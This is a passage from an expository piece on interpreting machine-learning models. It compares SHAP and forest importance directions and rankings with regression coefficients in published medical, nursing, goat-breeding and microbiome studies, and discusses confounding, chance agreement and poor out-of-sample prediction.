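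Remedios and colleagues took the 20 features with the highest SHAP importance in each of four groups (all patients, lean, overweight and obese) and fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature. Every regression adjusted for age, sex, BMI and contrast, but not for the other measurements. The odds ratios almost always had the same direction as the SHAP values. After correction for multiple tests, 18 of the 20 odds ratios were significant for all patients, 17 for lean patients, 14 for overweight patients and 17 for obese patients. The researchers conclude that the directions are robust across both kinds of model.

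This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a joint regression, which would include all the measurements at once. In the earlier painkiller example, a forest that often splits on dose instead of severity could agree with a regression on dose alone, and both would have the wrong sign for the drug's effect. Measurements of fat, muscle and the pancreas could stand in for each other in the same way.

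The one-feature regressions show that, among patients of the same age, sex and BMI, those with fattier muscle were more likely to have diabetes. They cannot show whether muscle fat would still be associated with diabetes among patients with equally fatty livers. A joint regression could address that question, but because each structure has 11 overlapping measurements, the coefficients would be imprecise unless the researchers first chose one or two per structure.

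The regressions used the same patients as the forest and the features it had selected, so chance associations could appear in both. Agreement between the three weight groups is better evidence, because each group contains different people. Fatty muscle ranked first or second in all three groups and was positively associated with diabetes in each, though every patient came from the same medical centre.

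SHAP directions also showed that a lower BMI raised the predicted risk of diabetes among lean patients. Unsigned scores would not have shown this. Remedios and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had less muscle, a hypothesis other researchers could test.

### Matching signs from models that predict badly

Park, Gan and colleagues (2026) made the stricter comparison in *Five‐Year Changes in Nurses’ Compassion Competence and Associated Factors*. They studied 332 South Korean nurses and tried to predict how much each nurse's compassionate care score changed between 2018 and 2022. A linear regression included all 12 features together, as 16 terms after the categories were coded. A forest and two gradient boosting programs used the same terms.

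The researchers determined each feature's direction in the forest from the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values. The forest's ten most important terms all have the same sign as in the joint regression.

Changes in staffing ranked second in the forest. Nurses who reported bigger improvements in staffing had slightly larger gains in compassion (correlation 0.06), but both the joint regression and the forest gave staffing a negative direction. Staffing and nurses' participation in hospital affairs tended to improve together (correlation 0.57), and participation had a positive direction in both models. A researcher who took the forest's sign from the simple correlation would have reported a positive direction for staffing.

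However, neither model could predict new cases. In cross-validation, R-squared averaged −0.03 for the regression and −0.07 for the forest, so both did worse than predicting the average change for everyone, although the forest's R-squared was 0.35 on its own training data. Of the ten matching coefficients, only the one for age was significant, and its interval barely excluded zero. The interval for staffing ran from −0.138 to 0.016.

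Two models fitted to the same sample can agree on patterns that are due to chance. If a useless feature happens to rise with the outcome among these 332 nurses, the regression will probably give it a positive coefficient, and the forest will probably predict higher values as the feature increases.

Park and colleagues also fitted each machine learning model to 500 training sets, and the directions for participation and staffing were the same every time. But each training set contained about 80% of the nurses from the same sample, so this consistency is little evidence of what a new sample would give. The researchers treat the results as exploratory and recommend intervention studies before managers act on them.

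When a forest and a joint regression agree on a direction, a curved relationship is less likely to have produced the regression's sign, because a forest doesn't assume straight lines. Agreement does not rule out chance, confounding or biased sampling. The four matching signs in the chemistry benchmark are more convincing than the ten in the nurses' data because both chemistry models predicted new molecules well.

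If the signs conflict, the researcher should first check whether the forest's direction, like the regression coefficient, holds the other features fixed. It may not, as with height in the fish data. If it does, the conflict could come from a curved relationship, an interaction or the forest's use of one correlated feature in place of another.

### Why rankings disagree

A feature can also rank highly in a forest that predicts less well than the regression. Rodríguez-Vargas, Rivas-Flores and colleagues (2026) studied 920 goats in Peru in *Predicting Pregnancy After Fixed-Time Artificial Insemination in Goats*. Semen type, insemination site and cervical mucus were important in both models. The dose of a fertility hormone contributed heavily to the forest's predictions but was not significant in the logistic regression.

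This resembles the result for knowledge in Ghana, but here the regression had the higher AUC and accuracy. If the hormone had a strong curved effect that the regression missed, the forest should have predicted better. The comparison may favour the regression somewhat, because Rodríguez-Vargas and colleagues appear to have chosen its features using all the goats before cross-validation. Hormone doses may also have varied between farms. If so, the forest could have used dose to identify the farm, much as a forest could use random numbers to identify molecules in the chemistry dispute.

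How importance is scored can matter as much as the model. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism* lists each model's ten most important predictors of blood clots in hospital patients. Logistic regression shares nine of its ten with gradient boosting and seven with the random forest. A central line, a tube placed in a large vein, ranks first in the regression and in gradient boosting but is missing from the forest's list, which includes the numerical variables oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride level. Gradient boosting also uses trees, so trees alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suspect it comes from how the forest's importance was computed.

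In *A retrospective study of differential prognostic factors*, age ranked last in a lasso but first in a forest among patients aged 50 or over with colorectal cancer. The rankings might differ because age has a curved association with survival. Age could also have come last in the lasso because one year is a small unit, if the researchers ranked the coefficients without standardising them.

More data do not necessarily remove these disagreements. In *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019) predicted seven diseases using records from a health system with 899,128 patients. Importance scores from different methods correlated poorly, even when the models were about equally accurate. The closest agreement was between permutation scores for forests and gradient boosting. Researchers comparing a forest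 with a regression should therefore compute permutation importance for both, on the same test cases, before they attribute a difference in rankings to a curved relationship or an interaction.

Rankings can even change when the type of model stays the same. In *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023) used forests to predict strokes among 4,512 people. Ordinary permutation importance ranked two closely correlated measures of lung function highest. The researchers then grew new forests after replacing features with knockoffs, artificial copies that keep a feature's correlations with the other features but have no link of their own to the outcome. With this method, medications and medical risk factors contributed most to identifying people who had strokes.

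### What published papers report

Reviews of medical prediction studies suggest that unsigned importance scores are the most common way to explain models. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* covers 121 studies, of which 61 explained their models: 45 reported importance rankings, nine used SHAP and one used partial dependence plots. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence Models for Time-to-Event Outcome* found 25 cardiovascular studies that interpreted their models, of which 14 used importance scores, six used SHAP and four used partial dependence.

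These figures do not show how many papers reported importance alone, because some studies used several methods, and 23 of the 61 palliative care studies used an interpretable model such as a logistic regression or a decision tree. SHAP charts do not always show direction. The figures also do not show how often researchers read a direction into an unsigned score, so the wording in the binge-eating study may be common or rare.

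Readers often cannot tell which score a paper used. According to *A systematic review of machine learning models for management, prediction and classification*, of the 15 studies of acute respiratory distress syndrome that explained their models, 13 used feature importance, and most did not specify how they obtained it. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 77 studies and found that many did not fully define their features or justify their explanations, which made the results harder for clinicians to use.

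*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers* takes a more careful approach. The researchers take the direction for each type of bacteria only from logistic regression, and call it stable if the coefficient has the same sign in at least eight of ten cross-validation folds. They chose this threshold before seeing the results, and warn that the folds share much of their training data. They give no direction for their gradient boosting model because its relationships may not be linear. Partial dependence or ALE plots could show those relationships without reducing each to a single sign.
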